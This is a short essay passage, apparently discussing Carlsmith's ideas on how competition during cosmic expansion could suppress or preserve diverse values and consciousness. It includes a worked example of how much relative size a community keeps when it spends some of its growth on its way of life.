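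### Values that nobody can see

Suppose all of this works, and a thousand groups keep their shares and their original aims through ten billion years of expansion. Despite their different values, they would all live the same way during that time, building the same probes, saving at the same rate and keeping the same defences. Someone who hopes that the future will contain music, friendship or religious practice would see none of it until the race ended. If the workers who carry out the expansion are conscious, their lives also matter in the meantime, and those lives would depend on what the work required, not on what their owners valued.

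Competitors could also share the same values and act differently. Carlsmith suggested that a world of agents who all wanted power might still be as varied as an ecosystem. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, so competitors with the same aim might need many different strategies. He also thought that any sufficiently intelligent mind that can model itself might be conscious. Nobody knows whether that is true, but if it is, competition couldn't easily remove consciousness.

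Groups could express their values sooner if the agents who compete were separate from those who enjoy the results. Carlsmith gave the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. AI systems could similarly earn money and provide defence for communities that lived in very different ways. Spending on their ways of life would still slow the communities' growth, and the relative size they lost would depend on how much growth remained. If rivals could grow only another thousandfold, a community that gave up 1% of its growth rate for its way of life would keep 93% of its relative size, and one that gave up 10% would keep half.
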